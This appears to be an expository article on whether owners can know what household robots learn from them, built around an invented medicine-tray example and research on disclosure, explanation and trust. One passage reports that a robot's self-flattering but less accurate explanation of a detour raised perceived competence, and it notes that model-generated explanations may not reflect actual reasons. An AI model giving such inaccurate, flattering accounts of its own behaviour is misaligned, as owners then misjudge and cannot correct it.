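# Transparency of robot learning to owners

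## How household robots learn from their owners

Household robots clean, carry, fetch, give reminders or keep people company in a private home. A manufacturer can program much of this in advance, but not where a family keeps its cups or when one of them takes medicine, so designers let the robot learn these details from the people around it. A user-adapted robot is one whose behaviour changes after sale because of what its users do, say or show. A learned plan is a course of action that the robot acquires in this way, together with the conditions that trigger it. The manufacturer's engineers did not write the learned plan, and the owner (the person who keeps the robot at home and may teach or correct it) did not write it directly either and often discovers what it is only when the robot acts.

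### The medicine tray

Ada, an invented owner, lives alone and takes tablets in the evening. Every evening for two weeks, she sits on the sofa, calls the robot at eight and tells it to bring the tray with her medicine. After that, the robot brings the tray to the sofa at eight without being called. Ada concludes that it has learned to bring her the medicine.

The robot may have learned any of at least three lessons from what it recorded: go to Ada at eight, go to the sofa at eight, or go to whoever sits on the sofa at eight. All three produce the same trip as long as Ada is on the sofa. When she is somewhere else, where the robot goes depends on which lesson it learned.

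| At eight o'clock | "Go to Ada" | "Go to the sofa" | "Go to whoever sits on the sofa" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada is on the sofa | Ada gets the tray | Ada gets the tray | Ada gets the tray |
| Ada is in bed and the sofa is empty | The tray goes to the bedroom | The tray goes to an empty sofa | The robot stays where it is |
| Ada is in the kitchen and her grandson is on the sofa | The tray goes to the kitchen | The grandson gets the tray | The grandson gets the tray |

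More evenings of the usual kind do not help distinguish the three lessons. Each lesson predicts those evenings equally well, so P(evenings | lesson) is the same for all three. By Bayes' rule, the odds between the lessons are therefore the same after two weeks as before, and another year would not change them. The learning algorithm has to settle on one lesson for reasons other than the evidence, such as what its sensors happen to register, and Ada cannot work out which one by watching. Even an unusual evening may not be enough. If the robot takes the tray to the grandson, Ada can rule out "go to Ada", but only after a child has had her tablets in front of him, and she still does not know what the robot will do when the sofa is empty.

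*A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) describes the general problem as a gap between what the robot has learned and what the human thinks it has learned. Its example is a robot arm that watches a person fit one leg to a chair and then must fit the rest. The person does not know whether the arm has learned to insert the legs correctly or will break them.

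Let π(s) be what the robot does in situation s. This mapping from situations to actions is the robot's policy. Let π̂(s) be what Ada expects it to do, based on her mental model, which is her picture of what the robot knows and will do. More exactly, the gap is the set of situations in which the two differ, {s : π(s) ≠ π̂(s)}. If Ada believes the robot learned "go to Ada" but it learned "go to the sofa", the gap includes every evening she spends elsewhere and no evening she spends on the sofa. She could go months without a surprise while the gap stayed the same size, so a lack of surprises is weak evidence that an owner understands her robot.

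Disclosure is any way the robot or its app tells or shows the owner what the robot has learned. It is meant to narrow the gap between what the robot has learned and what the owner thinks it has learned, before that gap causes a problem. How hard this is depends a lot on how the robot stores what it has learned.

### What the robot keeps

The easy case is a rule that the owner entered herself. *Teach Me–Show Me* (Saunders, Syrdal and colleagues, 2016) describes a rule editor for a robot in a sensor-fitted British house. A resident can enter a line such as "if the microwave is on, go to the kitchen and raise your tray", and the program turns the condition into a database query. Another sample rule sends the robot to the user's location instead of to the kitchen. Ada needs this distinction between a person and a place. A rule of this kind has to name one or the other, and anyone who can open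 it can see which.

In learning from demonstration, a robot derives a skill from examples that a person performs. Robots store these skills in forms that vary widely in how easily people can read them. Belardinelli, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Train your robot in AR*, describe a system at the readable end, which they set up in an office lobby at the Honda Research Institute Europe. Participants wore augmented reality glasses, which overlay computer images on the user's view of the room, and showed a virtual robot how to use virtual kitchen appliances. The system stored each skill as symbols for the conditions under which it applies, the actions and the effects. It could therefore express the skill as a sentence, such as that the microwave can change the temperature of milk from warm to hot. It then asked yes/no questions to find out how widely the skill applied, such as whether the microwave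 would also heat cola. Where the answers allowed, it generalized to broader categories, for instance from white bread and bagels to bread in general.

After their first session, 33 participants rated how well they felt they understood the system, with a median of 4 out of 6. That is encouraging, but the participants were associates and PhD students at the institute, and the robot's world contained only five appliances and three attributes of food. People who feel they understand a system may still predict its behavior incorrectly.

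Imitation learning with a neural network is at the other end of the range. The robot still learns from demonstrations, but it stores what it learns as a policy made up of a very large set of numerical weights. No single weight stands for Ada or for the sofa, so she cannot look up what the robot has learned about either. Habibian and colleagues write that in the worst case people cannot predict what such a robot will do until they have deployed it and tested it extensively. Corrections are stored in the weights too. In interactive imitation learning, a person steps in when the robot goes wrong and shows it the right action, which becomes another training example. Suppose Ada steers the robot from the sofa to the bedroom one night when she is ill. She knows what she corrected, but not whether the robot will now come to the bedroom every night or only when she is in it.

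Preferences differ from other lessons because the owner may never have stated them. *Adapting robot task planning to user preferences*, by Canal, Alenyà and Torras, describes a robot that helps a person put on a shoe. The robot asks the user to rate their confidence with it from 0 to 10 and their current comfort from 0 to 5. Fuzzy rules, which work with degrees instead of a plain yes or no, use the answers to set how fast the robot moves (quick, intermediate or slow) and whether it announces each action first. The planner, which chooses the sequence of actions, then adds a penalty to every action that departs from these settings. The robot adjusts the penalties using a satisfaction score after each session. In tests with simulated users, the method adapted quickly, even when the first guess about the user was wrong.

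The two settings would be simple to show on a screen, and the penalties somewhat harder. The person cannot easily see how her answer leads to the result. Canal and colleagues reasonably chose questions that seem unrelated to the preferences, because people find it easier to give a score. But someone who reports a middling level of comfort has no particular reason to suspect that her answer has changed the speed of the robot's arm.

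Some systems let the person choose between two motions and use the choices to infer a reward function, which describes in numbers what the robot is trying to achieve. An owner would learn very little from an app that simply printed those numbers.

A robot can also infer routines from sensors without being deliberately taught. The house that Saunders and colleagues used had around 50 simple sensors, on things like the fridge door, the taps and the bed, plus ceiling cameras that located people. In their "Show Me" program, the resident carried out an activity, such as preparing a meal, and named it. The program learned to recognise the activity from the log of sensor readings and then treated it as another sensor, so rules could refer to whether "preparing a meal" was true or false. The name is easy to read, but it doesn't show which sensor readings count as the activity. In practice, "preparing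 a meal" might mean that someone opened the fridge and then switched on the oven. Only three people took part in the preliminary evaluation of this component.

In Ada's case, the choice of sensors could determine whether the robot learns to go to her or to the sofa. If the robot's only information about the sofa comes from a pressure pad under the cushion, it cannot represent "go to Ada", because the pad does not register who is sitting on it. An app that reported "evening medicine routine learned" would be accurate, but Ada still would not know which of the two the robot had learned.

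The newest form of storage is the memory of a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and used for many tasks, including robot control and conversation. A common design saves short notes in ordinary language and gives the relevant ones back to the model in later conversations. These notes are about as readable as anything a robot could keep, but they can still be ambiguous. "Ada has her tablets on the sofa at eight" is true, clear, and compatible with all three lessons. The robot's behavior on the evening when the sofa is empty therefore depends on how the model interprets the note.

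### Robots on the market in late 2026

NEO, from 1X, an American company with Norwegian roots, is the humanoid that comes closest to a user-adapted home robot. 1X opened orders in October 2025 at $20,000, or $499 a month for a subscription with later delivery (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025, *NEO Home Robot*). At the end of April 2026, the company reported in *NEO Factory* (2026) that its own staff had priority for the robots then coming off the line, to test them at home, and repeated its promise that the first customers would get theirs in 2026. On 3 November, the technology journalist Koetsier (2026) still called NEO "upcoming" in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*. Some 1X employees were by then using detached NEO heads, including one described as a factory defect, to control their homes. Most of the evidence about NEO's openness towards its owners therefore comes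 from 1X's announcements, and very little comes from owners themselves.

1X has announced several ways for its NEO robot to learn. Its memory lets it recall earlier conversations and adapt its responses, for example to keep track of grocery lists, birthdays and progress in language lessons. If NEO does not know a chore, the owner can book a 1X employee, called an Expert, to guide it remotely, and the robot is supposed to learn from the session. According to eWeek's *1X Opens US Factory, Targets 10,000 Humanoid Robots in First Year*, owners can also teach tasks by demonstrating them with a virtual reality (VR) headset and controllers. 1X's product page, *NEO*, lists piloting by app and VR device as remote control, so it is unclear how much of this is teaching.

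1X says the app's functions include managing the chore schedule, communicating remotely and monitoring the robot. eWeek's *1X NEO Humanoid Robot Offers Home Chore Help* also lists performance tracking and a way to review which data the robot shares. Light rings at the robot's ears signal its battery level and attention, and change colour while an Expert is connected, according to *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* in the Czech technology magazine SMARTmania.

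An owner can check what NEO has on its schedule, whether it is paying attention, whether a stranger is controlling it and what data leaves the house. But in the launch post, 1X does not explain whether she can read, correct or delete what NEO remembers about her, or whether that memory is stored in the robot or on the company's servers. The app may well have a screen for this, but the post does not mention one.

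Robot vacuums are a much easier case for transparency. A mapping vacuum mainly learns the home's floor plan, which its app usually draws as a map where the owner can name rooms and mark areas as off limits. If the vacuum has missed a room, the owner can see the gap on the map. Companion robots are harder because some of what they learn can't be drawn this way. Sony has marketed its robot dog aibo, relaunched in 2018, as a pet whose personality develops with the way people treat it, and an owner can't inspect that personality as directly as a floor plan.

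Other humanoid robots are further from home use. Tesla Mag's *XPENG repousse la production de masse de son robot IRON à 2027* (2026) reported in late November that Tesla aims to deliver its Optimus robot to outside customers towards the end of 2027, and that the Chinese carmaker XPENG intends its IRON robot for shops.

### Learning at home and learning at the manufacturer

When a company says that its robot "learns", it may mean that the robot changed because of its own household, or that the company trained a new model on data from many places and sent it to every robot as an update. Only the first makes a robot user-adapted, but the two can look identical to the owner.

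Figure, a Californian robot maker, offers an unusually pure example of central training. In September 2026 it published tests of a model called Helix 2.5, in which a robot tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes it had never entered. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* reports that the company used a fixed version of the model without adapting it to each home. The robot completed 56% of trials, against 9% for a comparable model without pretraining on Figure's dataset of human behaviour, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. These are the company's own figures, and the robot is not for sale to households. If it were, and worked in the same way, it would learn nothing from Ada's evenings, so there would be no learned plan to disclose.

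Jang and colleagues promise both that NEO will develop new skills with continued use and that its abilities will grow with every software update. 1X's *Redwood AI* (2025), which introduced the model that controls the robot's body, says that training on both successes and failures allows NEO to learn from every interaction. In January 2026, the company announced another model, trained on internet video and then on robot data, for tasks and objects the robot has never encountered (1X, 2026). SMARTmania reports that each Expert session improves the base model that all NEOs run on, and that the robot should need less help with a similar job next time. These accounts leave it unclear whether an owner who books a laundry session has taught her own robot something or has contributed a little to an update that will reach every NEO some months later.

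The difference matters to Ada if the robot starts bringing the tray to the bedroom. If it learned this from her correction on the night she was ill, the cause is in her home and she can try to undo it. If an update caused the change, she may well spend the evening wondering what she taught the robot, even though she did nothing to cause it.

The company's assurances about data mostly concern the central route. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes 1X's promise that it does not use data from household tasks to profile owners, and that owners can opt out of helping to improve NEO. SMARTmania adds that the robot is also supposed to work without data sharing. Owners can therefore keep their household data from being used to train other people's robots, but the launch post mentions no similar setting for what their own robot remembers about them.

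## What it means for an owner to know what a robot has learned

*Making Robot Behaviors Automatically Transparent* (Walker, 2025) defines a robot as transparent if it gives people enough information about its internal state to accomplish their objectives. Reading out the weather forecast doesn't make a robot more transparent, because the forecast contains no information about the robot. If 1X added a screen to NEO's app that listed everything the robot remembers about its household, whether an owner then knew what NEO had learned would depend on what she could do with the list.

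People's objectives depend on their role. Walker takes five roles from earlier research (supervisor, operator, bystander, teammate and mechanic) and adds the adapter, who makes lasting changes to how the robot behaves. With a user-adapted robot, someone can become an adapter without meaning to, as Ada did by sitting on the same sofa for two weeks. Walker notes that anyone who changes a robot has to understand how the new behaviour will work out in other situations, and Ada can't yet do that.

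For an owner, knowing what a robot has learned means being able to predict what it will do in a new situation, notice when it has learned something wrong, and correct the mistake. The robot's learning is transparent to her to the extent that the robot or its app gives her the information she needs to do these things.

The other two abilities depend on prediction but don't automatically follow from it. If asked, Ada might correctly predict that the robot would take the tray to her grandson when he is on the sofa. But she will spot that problem in advance only if she thinks of the case, and nobody thinks through every combination of people, rooms and times. To correct the lesson, she also needs to know whether the robot can learn the right one. If its only information about the sofa comes from a pressure pad, she could correct it every night for a month without teaching it to bring the tray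 to her. The most useful thing the app could show her is that the robot cannot tell people apart.

### Related ideas that fall short

A robot can reveal its current goal by the way it moves. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) defines two properties of motion. Motion is predictable if it follows the path that an observer who knows the goal expects, and legible if an observer who sees the start of the path can quickly work out the goal. The paper's models assume that people expect robots to be efficient, so the most predictable path to a goal is the most efficient one, for instance the shortest.

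For legibility, let d(G) be the detour that the robot would have made if its goal were G: the cost of the path so far, plus the lowest cost of getting from there to G, minus the lowest cost of going to G from the start. The observer's belief in each goal is then

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) · exp(−d(G)).

Suppose a robot arm is reaching for the left of two cups, and an observer initially thinks either cup is equally likely to be the target. If the arm goes straight for the left cup, the detour might be 0 for that cup and 0.1 for the right one, and the observer's belief in the left cup is 1/(1 + e^−0.1), about 52%. If the arm swings out to the left first, the detours might be 0.3 and 1.5, and her belief rises to 1/(1 + e^−1.2), about 77%. The swing makes the motion more legible but less predictable. Experiments by Dragan and colleagues confirmed that these two properties can conflict. Exaggeration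 helps only up to a point. In *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013), novice observers found motion exaggerated beyond that point confusing and became less confident that they knew what the robot intended.

Legible motion would show Ada early that the robot was heading for the sofa. But on an ordinary evening all three lessons lead it there, so she still wouldn't know which one it had learned. Predictable motion in this technical sense doesn't help either, since it concerns the path to a goal she already knows. Ada needs to predict what the robot's goal will be on a future evening.

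She could also ask the robot to explain itself. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) separates local explanations, which concern one particular act, from global explanations of how a system works in general. "I came to the sofa because it is eight o'clock" is a local explanation, and it fits all three lessons. The scoresheet includes a box for whether an explanation indicates how far it generalises. That indication would help Ada, for example if the robot added "and I would have come whoever was sitting here." A global explanation from the manufacturer is unlikely to provide it, because it describes every robot of that model and only Ada's robot has the learned plan.

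An explanation may also be untrue. Winikoff and colleagues suggest finding two situations in which the system acts differently, then checking whether its explanation mentions only features the situations share. If the robot goes to the sofa on Monday evening and to the bedroom at the same time on Tuesday, and gives the time as its reason on both evenings, the time can't be the whole reason.

Notices about data collection describe the data a robot learns from. They can help an owner rule out some things the robot might have learned. For example, if Ada reads that the robot has no camera or microphone, she might guess that it doesn't recognise her. But if she reads that its camera records the living room, she still won't know what the robot has learned from the recordings.

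The closest related idea is the scrutable user model, which the Australian computer scientist Judy Kay developed largely through teaching software. A user model is the information a program stores about a person, such as its estimate of which topics a student has mastered. It is scrutable if that person can inspect and change it. This covers much of what an owner needs, including correction, and a list of NEO's memories with an edit button would be a scrutable user model. However, a user model describes the person, while a learned plan determines what the robot does. Ada can't learn where the tray will go from the note about her tablets, even though the note is correct.

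### Watching the robot or reading a summary

A robot can show its owner what it has learned in two ways, which Habibian and colleagues call implicit and explicit communication, and it can use both. In implicit communication, the person infers what the robot has learned from its behaviour, often as a by-product of teaching it. Their review describes a leg exoskeleton that learns which gait its wearer prefers by having her try several and respond to each. The wearer can feel how the robot is adapting to her. In explicit communication, the robot turns what it has learned into a signal made for people, for example by highlighting on a screen the moments that matter most to the task.

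A robot's behaviour comes directly from its policy, so it can't misdescribe that policy. But it only covers situations that have come up, and people can misread it, as Walker found in experiments with a learning robot. A summary can also cover situations that haven't come up yet, such as an evening when the sofa is empty. However, the process that produces the summary may differ from the one that moves the robot, so the owner has to trust that the two match.

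The content of the summary also matters. Walker distinguishes, among other things, a robot's current state, its intent, its reasons and its objectives, and argues that telling people the objective is efficient because it lets them predict many future actions. If Ada knew that the robot was trying to get the medicine to her by eight, she could fill in the whole table of evenings herself. Walker cautions that the robot may share the person's understanding of the objective but work from a different model of the world. For example, a robot that assumes whoever is on the sofa is Ada would pursue the right objective but hand the tray to the child.

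### Three hard cases

Even if the app gave Ada the full sensor log, every correction she has made and every weight in the network, she still couldn't say where the tray will go tomorrow. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes how a committee drafted a transparency standard. One problem the committee faced was whether something is transparent if people can inspect all of its parts but can't understand the behaviour that results. By the definition used here, the robot isn't transparent to Ada. An engineer with the right tools might predict its behaviour from the same data, in which case it would be transparent to the engineer.

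Another owner has no app but has watched her robot for months and can now usually say what it will do. She knows something about what it has learned, though mostly through her own effort, and her knowledge is weakest in rare situations, where she needs it most. If the sofa has a 1% chance of being empty at eight on any given evening, the chance that she has not seen this happen in 90 evenings is 0.99^90, or about 40%. She also finds out that the robot has learned something wrong only when she experiences the results, and the robot may change again once she has worked it out. It is fair to say that she understands the robot in familiar situations, but its learning isn't transparent.

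A robot that announces every act improves safety by helping its owner catch a mistake as it happens, but it gives her little basis for predicting the next one. "I am taking the tray to the sofa" is true, timely and easy to understand, and if Ada hears it from the kitchen, she can stop the robot before it reaches her grandson. But stopping one delivery doesn't teach her the rule behind it, so she has to be within earshot the next time too.

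### Measuring what an owner understands

The simplest measure is to ask people how well they understand the robot, as Belardinelli and colleagues did in the Honda lobby. Self-reports are easy to collect, and it matters whether an owner feels at ease with a robot in her home. But they don't reveal when someone is confidently wrong, and disclosure may make this more common. Winfield and colleagues cite research in which tools for explaining a model made people over-confident in it.

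A more direct measure, which some tests of robot displays use, asks the person to predict how well the robot will do and compares the answer with what happens:

gap = |predicted performance − actual performance|.

Suppose Ada's robot has learned to bring the tray to whoever sits on the sofa, and researchers test it on ten evenings. At first Ada believes the robot brings the tray to her wherever she is. Then the app reports that it does so on about six evenings in ten. She blames the rug in front of the sofa, and now expects the robot to fail on four of the evenings when she sits on the sofa.

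| Test evenings | Evenings when the tray reaches Ada | Her first prediction | Her prediction after the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada on the sofa (6) | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Ada in bed, sofa empty (2) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Ada in the kitchen, grandson on the sofa (2) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total (10) | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Gap in performance | | \|1.0 − 0.6\| = 0.4 | \|0.6 − 0.6\| = 0 |
| Evenings she predicts wrongly | | 4 | 8 |

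The report closes the gap completely, so Ada's trust is now calibrated, meaning that she relies on the robot about as much as its overall performance warrants. But she is wrong about eight evenings instead of four, so she understands the learned plan less well than before. A study of whether owners know what a robot has learned should therefore score each situation separately as well as compare totals. It should also record the sign of the difference, which the formula omits, because an owner who expects too much of a medicine robot is in more danger than one who expects too little.

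The test also has to include evenings when the robot would behave differently depending on which lesson it had learned. If Ada sat on the sofa on all ten evenings, she would get a perfect score with her first belief.

Prediction scores don't measure the other two abilities. To test whether owners can spot wrong lessons, researchers could plant some in the robot, then count how many of them the owners find and how many correct lessons they reject. For correction, Walker recommends assessing both what people think of the process and how good the robot's resulting behaviour is. In Ada's case, assessing the behaviour means checking where the tray goes after she has finished correcting the robot, including on evenings she didn't have in mind.

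### The IEEE levels for end users

The IEEE, an international professional body for engineers, has tried to make transparency testable in its standard 7001-2021 (IEEE, 2021). The standard covers all kinds of autonomous systems, from care robots to credit scoring, and sets levels from 0 to 5 for each of five groups, including end users. *Mind The Gap* (Schor, Norval and colleagues, 2024) gives the levels for users, and Winfield and colleagues give a version of the draft standard for robots. The right-hand column below applies these levels to Ada's robot.

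| Level | What users get | Could it reveal a learned plan? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Little or no transparency | No |
| 1 | Accessible information on scenarios and general principles, such as a user manual | Not if the manufacturer wrote it before the sale |
| 2 | Interactive training material, such as a simulation | Only if it runs on what Ada's own robot has learned |
| 3 | A brief explanation of the latest activity ("why did you just do that?") | In part, and only afterwards |
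| 4 | A brief explanation of what the system does in a given situation ("what would you do if…?") | Yes, if Ada asks about the right situation and the answer is true |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context | Possibly, depending on what it explains |

None of these levels mentions behaviour that a robot acquires after sale. Level 5 comes closest in its wording, but its explanations adapt to the user and need not cover changes in the robot. Level 4 is the closest in substance. Winfield and colleagues give the example of a user asking a care robot what it would do if she forgot to take her medicine, and they expect such answers to help her build a mental model of the robot. Ada could use this function to find out about the empty sofa, but only if she thought to ask. Warnings about data collection belong to a separate set of levels, for the public and bystanders.

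The drafters, Winfield and colleagues, name continual learning as one of the things that can make it very difficult to design transparency into a system. In their worked example of a hospital cleaning robot, they don't require the most detailed accident logs, partly because the robot will not learn. They also argue that assessing learning systems is worthwhile even if it only shows how opaque those systems are.

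An assessor checks whether the required function is present, which is easier than checking whether it gives people an accurate picture. In 2021, Winfield and colleagues judged that functions for answering "why" and "what if" questions were beyond the state of the art in robotics. Language models have since made these functions much easier to build, but not necessarily reliable. When Winikoff and colleagues asked ChatGPT to recommend activities for a city visit and explain its choices, it was better at producing explanations than they had expected. But they found no information on steps taken to ensure that the explanations reflected its actual reasons. A robot with a similar model could answer every question at level 4 and still leave Ada with a false picture.

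Designers have also had doubts. Schor and colleagues surveyed 40 people who build algorithmic systems and interviewed 22 of them in late 2021. Only 14 of the 40 said they were likely to provide level 4, and 10 said so of levels 2, 3 and 5. Each interviewee considered one of the first three levels in a specific scenario. Four found it appropriate, about half found it appropriate under certain conditions, and the rest did not. One asked how detailed an explanation should be. The scenarios concerned video moderation and credit scoring, so the results are only indirect evidence about robot makers. But the question of detail applies at least as much to a robot that has learned hundreds of small things about a home.

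IEEE intended the standard as an umbrella for more specific ones. A version for household robots could require the robot to answer "what would you do if…?" based on its current policy and to show the owner, without being asked, what it has learned since she bought it.

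## The case for showing owners what has been learned

Requiring household robots to show what they have learned would create engineering work for manufacturers and take up some of owners' attention, so it needs a justification. The four main arguments are that it prevents harm, helps owners teach and correct the robot, helps them trust the robot as much as its performance warrants, and respects their right to know what governs their own homes. The teaching argument has the most direct evidence. The safety argument rests mostly on reasoning, and the rights argument rests on a value judgement. Research on trust shows that people's trust in a robot can fail to match its performance, but it does not show that disclosure corrects this.

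### Safety

The safety argument runs as follows:

1. The same lesson can be harmless in one home and dangerous in another.
2. Which it is depends on facts about the home that the manufacturer doesn't have and the robot may be unable to sense.
3. Someone who lives there often knows those facts, but she can use them only if she also knows what the robot has learned.
4. Therefore, someone in the home should be able to see what the robot has learned before it causes harm.

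The lesson "Bring the tray to whoever sits on the sofa" is dangerous in Ada's home because her grandson visits, but an engineer reading it in the manufacturer's office would find nothing wrong with it.

Fixed safety limits work even while the owner is asleep, so a manufacturer might argue that they protect people better than an owner with an app can. Walker describes robot safety as a series of layers. At the lowest, an engineer can prove that the control software never exceeds a certain acceleration, which may remove the risk of grave injury on contact while assuming very little about people. But limits on speed and force would not stop a robot from gently carrying pills to a child at walking pace. Higher layers bound the probability of an accident by assuming that bystanders will behave in certain ways. Walker points out that these assumptions hold only if people correctly understand what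 the robot is about to do, so some of the limits depend on transparency.

The manufacturer could also add a limit for medicine, such as having the robot release the tray only after Ada enters a code. This would protect her grandson even if nobody knew which lesson the robot had learned, and for medicine it is probably a better safeguard than disclosure. But someone has to think of the hazard in advance. Suppose a robot learns to open the garden door at five because its owner usually waters the plants then. This is harmless until a toddler comes to stay. Manufacturers can't write a limit for every such case, but an owner who knows that the robot opens the door will probably think of it when she invites the toddler.

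The nearest real example involved discomfort, not injury. Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, studied homes with the Nest, which went on sale in 2011 as the first mass-market thermostat in the United States to use machine learning. It built a heating and cooling schedule from the temperature changes that people made. One owner turned the temperature down for his visiting daughter, who was pregnant and disliked hot weather, and complained that the Nest then treated this as a daily preference. He knew why he had made the change and that it was temporary, but the thermostat could not detect either. This supports the second premise, but it doesn't show that disclosure prevents accidents. That claim still rests on reasoning.

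### Teaching and correction

Disclosure may also make owners better teachers:

1. An owner corrects a robot by giving it new input, such as another demonstration or a changed setting.
2. The robot may draw the wrong lesson from the correction too.
3. If she can see what it learned from her input, she can tell whether the correction worked and choose the next one accordingly.
4. Therefore, owners teach and correct better when they can see the result.

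The thermostat study is an early test of this with a learning device people had bought for themselves. Between February and September 2012, Yang and Newman interviewed 23 people from 19 American households. Ten of the households also kept a diary for three weeks and sent in regular screenshots of the schedule and the Energy History, a log of when the heating or cooling had run.

The Nest thermostat showed owners what it had learned but not how it learned. They could view and edit its schedule on the wall unit, a phone or a computer. But the manufacturer didn't give details of how the device turned their adjustments into a schedule, and the brief instructions left owners unsure how it determined that nobody was home.

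Owners coped fairly well with the schedule. Three days after installation, one found that the Nest had produced a first version. Three days later he decided it was unsatisfactory and changed it. Another had spent the first week adjusting the temperature for fun. When he saw that the resulting schedule was "all over the map", he erased it and taught the device again, limiting himself to three adjustments a day. A third noticed in the Energy History that his air conditioner was running for ten or more hours a day. He raised the setting by one degree, and the air conditioner then ran for six or seven hours.

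The hidden part caused much more trouble. Later, the owner who had started again deleted some temporary changes from his schedule, and the Nest stopped learning from him. After nine months he still didn't know why, and he thought it was probably his fault. Others struggled with Auto-Away, a function that saved energy when the motion sensor had detected nobody for about two hours. One man thought it came on too rarely because he had told the thermostat too often that he was still at home. Months later, he decided instead that the device was in a bad place for detecting people. Another was working at home when Auto-Away let the temperature rise to about 80°F (27°C). He switched the function off, but was so unsure this would work that he walked past the thermostat every hour for the next six hours.

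The study had no comparison group, its participants were mostly affluent and good with technology, and the researchers couldn't check the owners' theories against the algorithm. Disclosure also matters less to some households. Nine participants said the Nest remembered their settings well enough, and many of them had regular routines. Still, the same people managed better with what they could see than with what they couldn't, which is consistent with the argument for disclosure. Experiments described later, which give people feedback while they teach a robot, test that argument more strictly.

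Ada can watch her robot work, whereas a thermostat works out of sight, and for many lessons watching is enough. If the robot puts a cup in the wrong cupboard, she will notice and can show it the right one. But she can't tell by watching who the tray is for, and people also misread what they do see.

Walker studied such misreadings in three online experiments. Participants watched videos in which a person asked a small wheeled robot to check one of eight boxes in a room. In some videos, the robot also looked into a box nobody had asked about. These detours followed a model that rewards the robot both for answering the request and for examining anything still unknown to it. Engineers use the second kind of reward because exploring helps robots learn.

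In the first experiment, 72 people rated the robots on five-point scales. A robot that went straight to the right box scored 4.30 for competence, while robots that made a detour scored between 3.46 and 3.67. The detours raised ratings of curiosity from 3.10 to between 3.59 and 3.76, which suggests that many viewers recognised the behaviour as curiosity. Others took it for an error or a lapse of attention. One viewer was no longer sure that the robot had reported the contents of the right box.

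In the second experiment, also with 72 people, one robot's detour turned out to be useful because the user next asked for the extra box. This robot scored 3.79 for competence, against 3.56 for one whose detour had no visible benefit. Viewers could also miss a detour entirely. When the robot inspected a rubbish bin, only 13 of the 72 mentioned the bin when describing the video.

An owner who mistakes exploration for a fault might correct it and so teach her robot to stop exploring. But the participants watched short videos of a stranger's robot, and someone who had lived with a robot for months might learn to recognise what it was doing.

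### Trust that matches performance

The third argument concerns how far owners rely on their robots:

1. Owners rely on a robot according to how well they think it has learned.
2. If they don't know what it has learned, they judge by other cues, which can mislead them.
3. Disclosure gives them better information.
4. Therefore, with disclosure, their reliance will match the robot's performance more closely.

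There is good evidence for the second premise. In *Providing a Robot with Learning Abilities Improves its Perception by Users*, people tended to prefer a robot that learned, and they rated its capabilities higher, even when it performed the task less well. Merely appearing to learn can have a similar effect. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Engagement Communication on Learning from Demonstration* (2020) describes an experiment in which people taught skills to robots that signalled their engagement in different ways or not at all. None of the robots had a learning algorithm, but participants' average ratings of their ability to learn were 2.10 for robots that gave no signals, 4.13 or 4.88 for robots that used one of two types of signal, and 5.63 for robots that used both.

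These results also suggest an objection to the third premise. An announcement about what the robot has learned is another cue, and could raise trust whether or not the robot deserves it. Walker's third experiment gives some reason to worry about this. It tested whether a robot could limit the damage from a detour by talking about it afterwards, and 120 people rated the results.

| What the robot did | What it said about the extra box | Competence (1–5) |
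|---|---|---|
| Went straight to the requested box | (no extra box) | 4.36 |
| Made a detour | Nothing | 3.42 |
| Made a detour | That it had checked the box, and what was inside | 3.53 |
| Made a detour | That it had checked the box because it was curious | 3.58 |
| Made a detour | That it had checked the box because it thought this would be useful to know | 3.76 |

Reporting what was in the box made no statistically significant difference to the robot's competence rating compared with saying nothing. Explaining the detour as curiosity or as useful to the user raised the rating, though not to the level of a robot that had done only what the user asked. The appeal to usefulness raised it most. But "I was curious" is closer to the truth, because the model behind the detours gives the robot extra reward for looking into an unknown box whether or not anyone needs the information. A manufacturer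 that chose explanations by how competent they made its robot seem would therefore pick the less accurate one.

The third premise covers only true information that helps the owner predict what the robot will do, not every reassuring remark. If the robot told Ada that it would bring her tablets to anyone on the sofa, she would rightly trust it less. A good test of disclosure is therefore whether people rely less on a robot that has learned something wrong. Asking them how well informed they feel is a poor substitute. Walker describes two ways researchers measured the awareness of people operating complex systems such as aircraft. Operators' answers to factual questions during a paused simulation helped to predict how well they performed, whereas their ratings of their own awareness helped to predict whether they would accept the system.

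Research on robots that learn in the home has mostly measured how much people trust them, not whether that trust is justified. In *Towards Cognitive Robots That People Accept in Their Home*, Moorman, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay (2022) proposed a study in which a robot learns to cut a banana and pour the correct medicine onto a plate. Each participant would watch one of four videos. In one, the robot downloads the skill from the cloud. In the other three, it learns by trial and error, either alone, with a person pressing green and red buttons to approve or disapprove, or with a person demonstrating parts of the task. For the test, a sharp metal knife would replace the plastic one, and drugs labelled as morphine, aspirin and antibiotics would replace the vitamins. The robot would make nine attempts, with an overall success rate of 80%, and participants could press a red button to stop it. The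 researchers planned to recruit 60 people online, 60 in the laboratory and at least 12 professional caregivers.

The researchers expected people to trust a robot more if they had seen it learn. But they kept its final performance the same in all four groups, so a rise in trust would not by itself mean that trust had become more accurate. They proposed measuring the average number of interventions with the stop button, which combines stops before a failure with stops before a success. Counting these separately could help to show whether trust had become more accurate.

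*Impacts of Robot Learning on User Attitude and Behavior* (Moorman, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues, 2023) reported that the more the learning method involved the user, the less humanlike the robot seemed. People viewed the robot more favourably when it was physically present, although the 2022 plan had predicted that they would trust it less. Care partners rated the robot's success with the medicine lower than the general population did. They may have judged it more accurately or been more cautious, and researchers would need to compare the ratings with the robot's actual success to tell which.

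The 2022 plan also proposed comparing a short account of what the robot had learned with an apology or an explanation of the cause, as ways to repair trust after a mistake. If the robot made the mistake because it had learned the wrong thing, restoring the owner's trust would be the wrong aim until somebody had corrected what it had learned.

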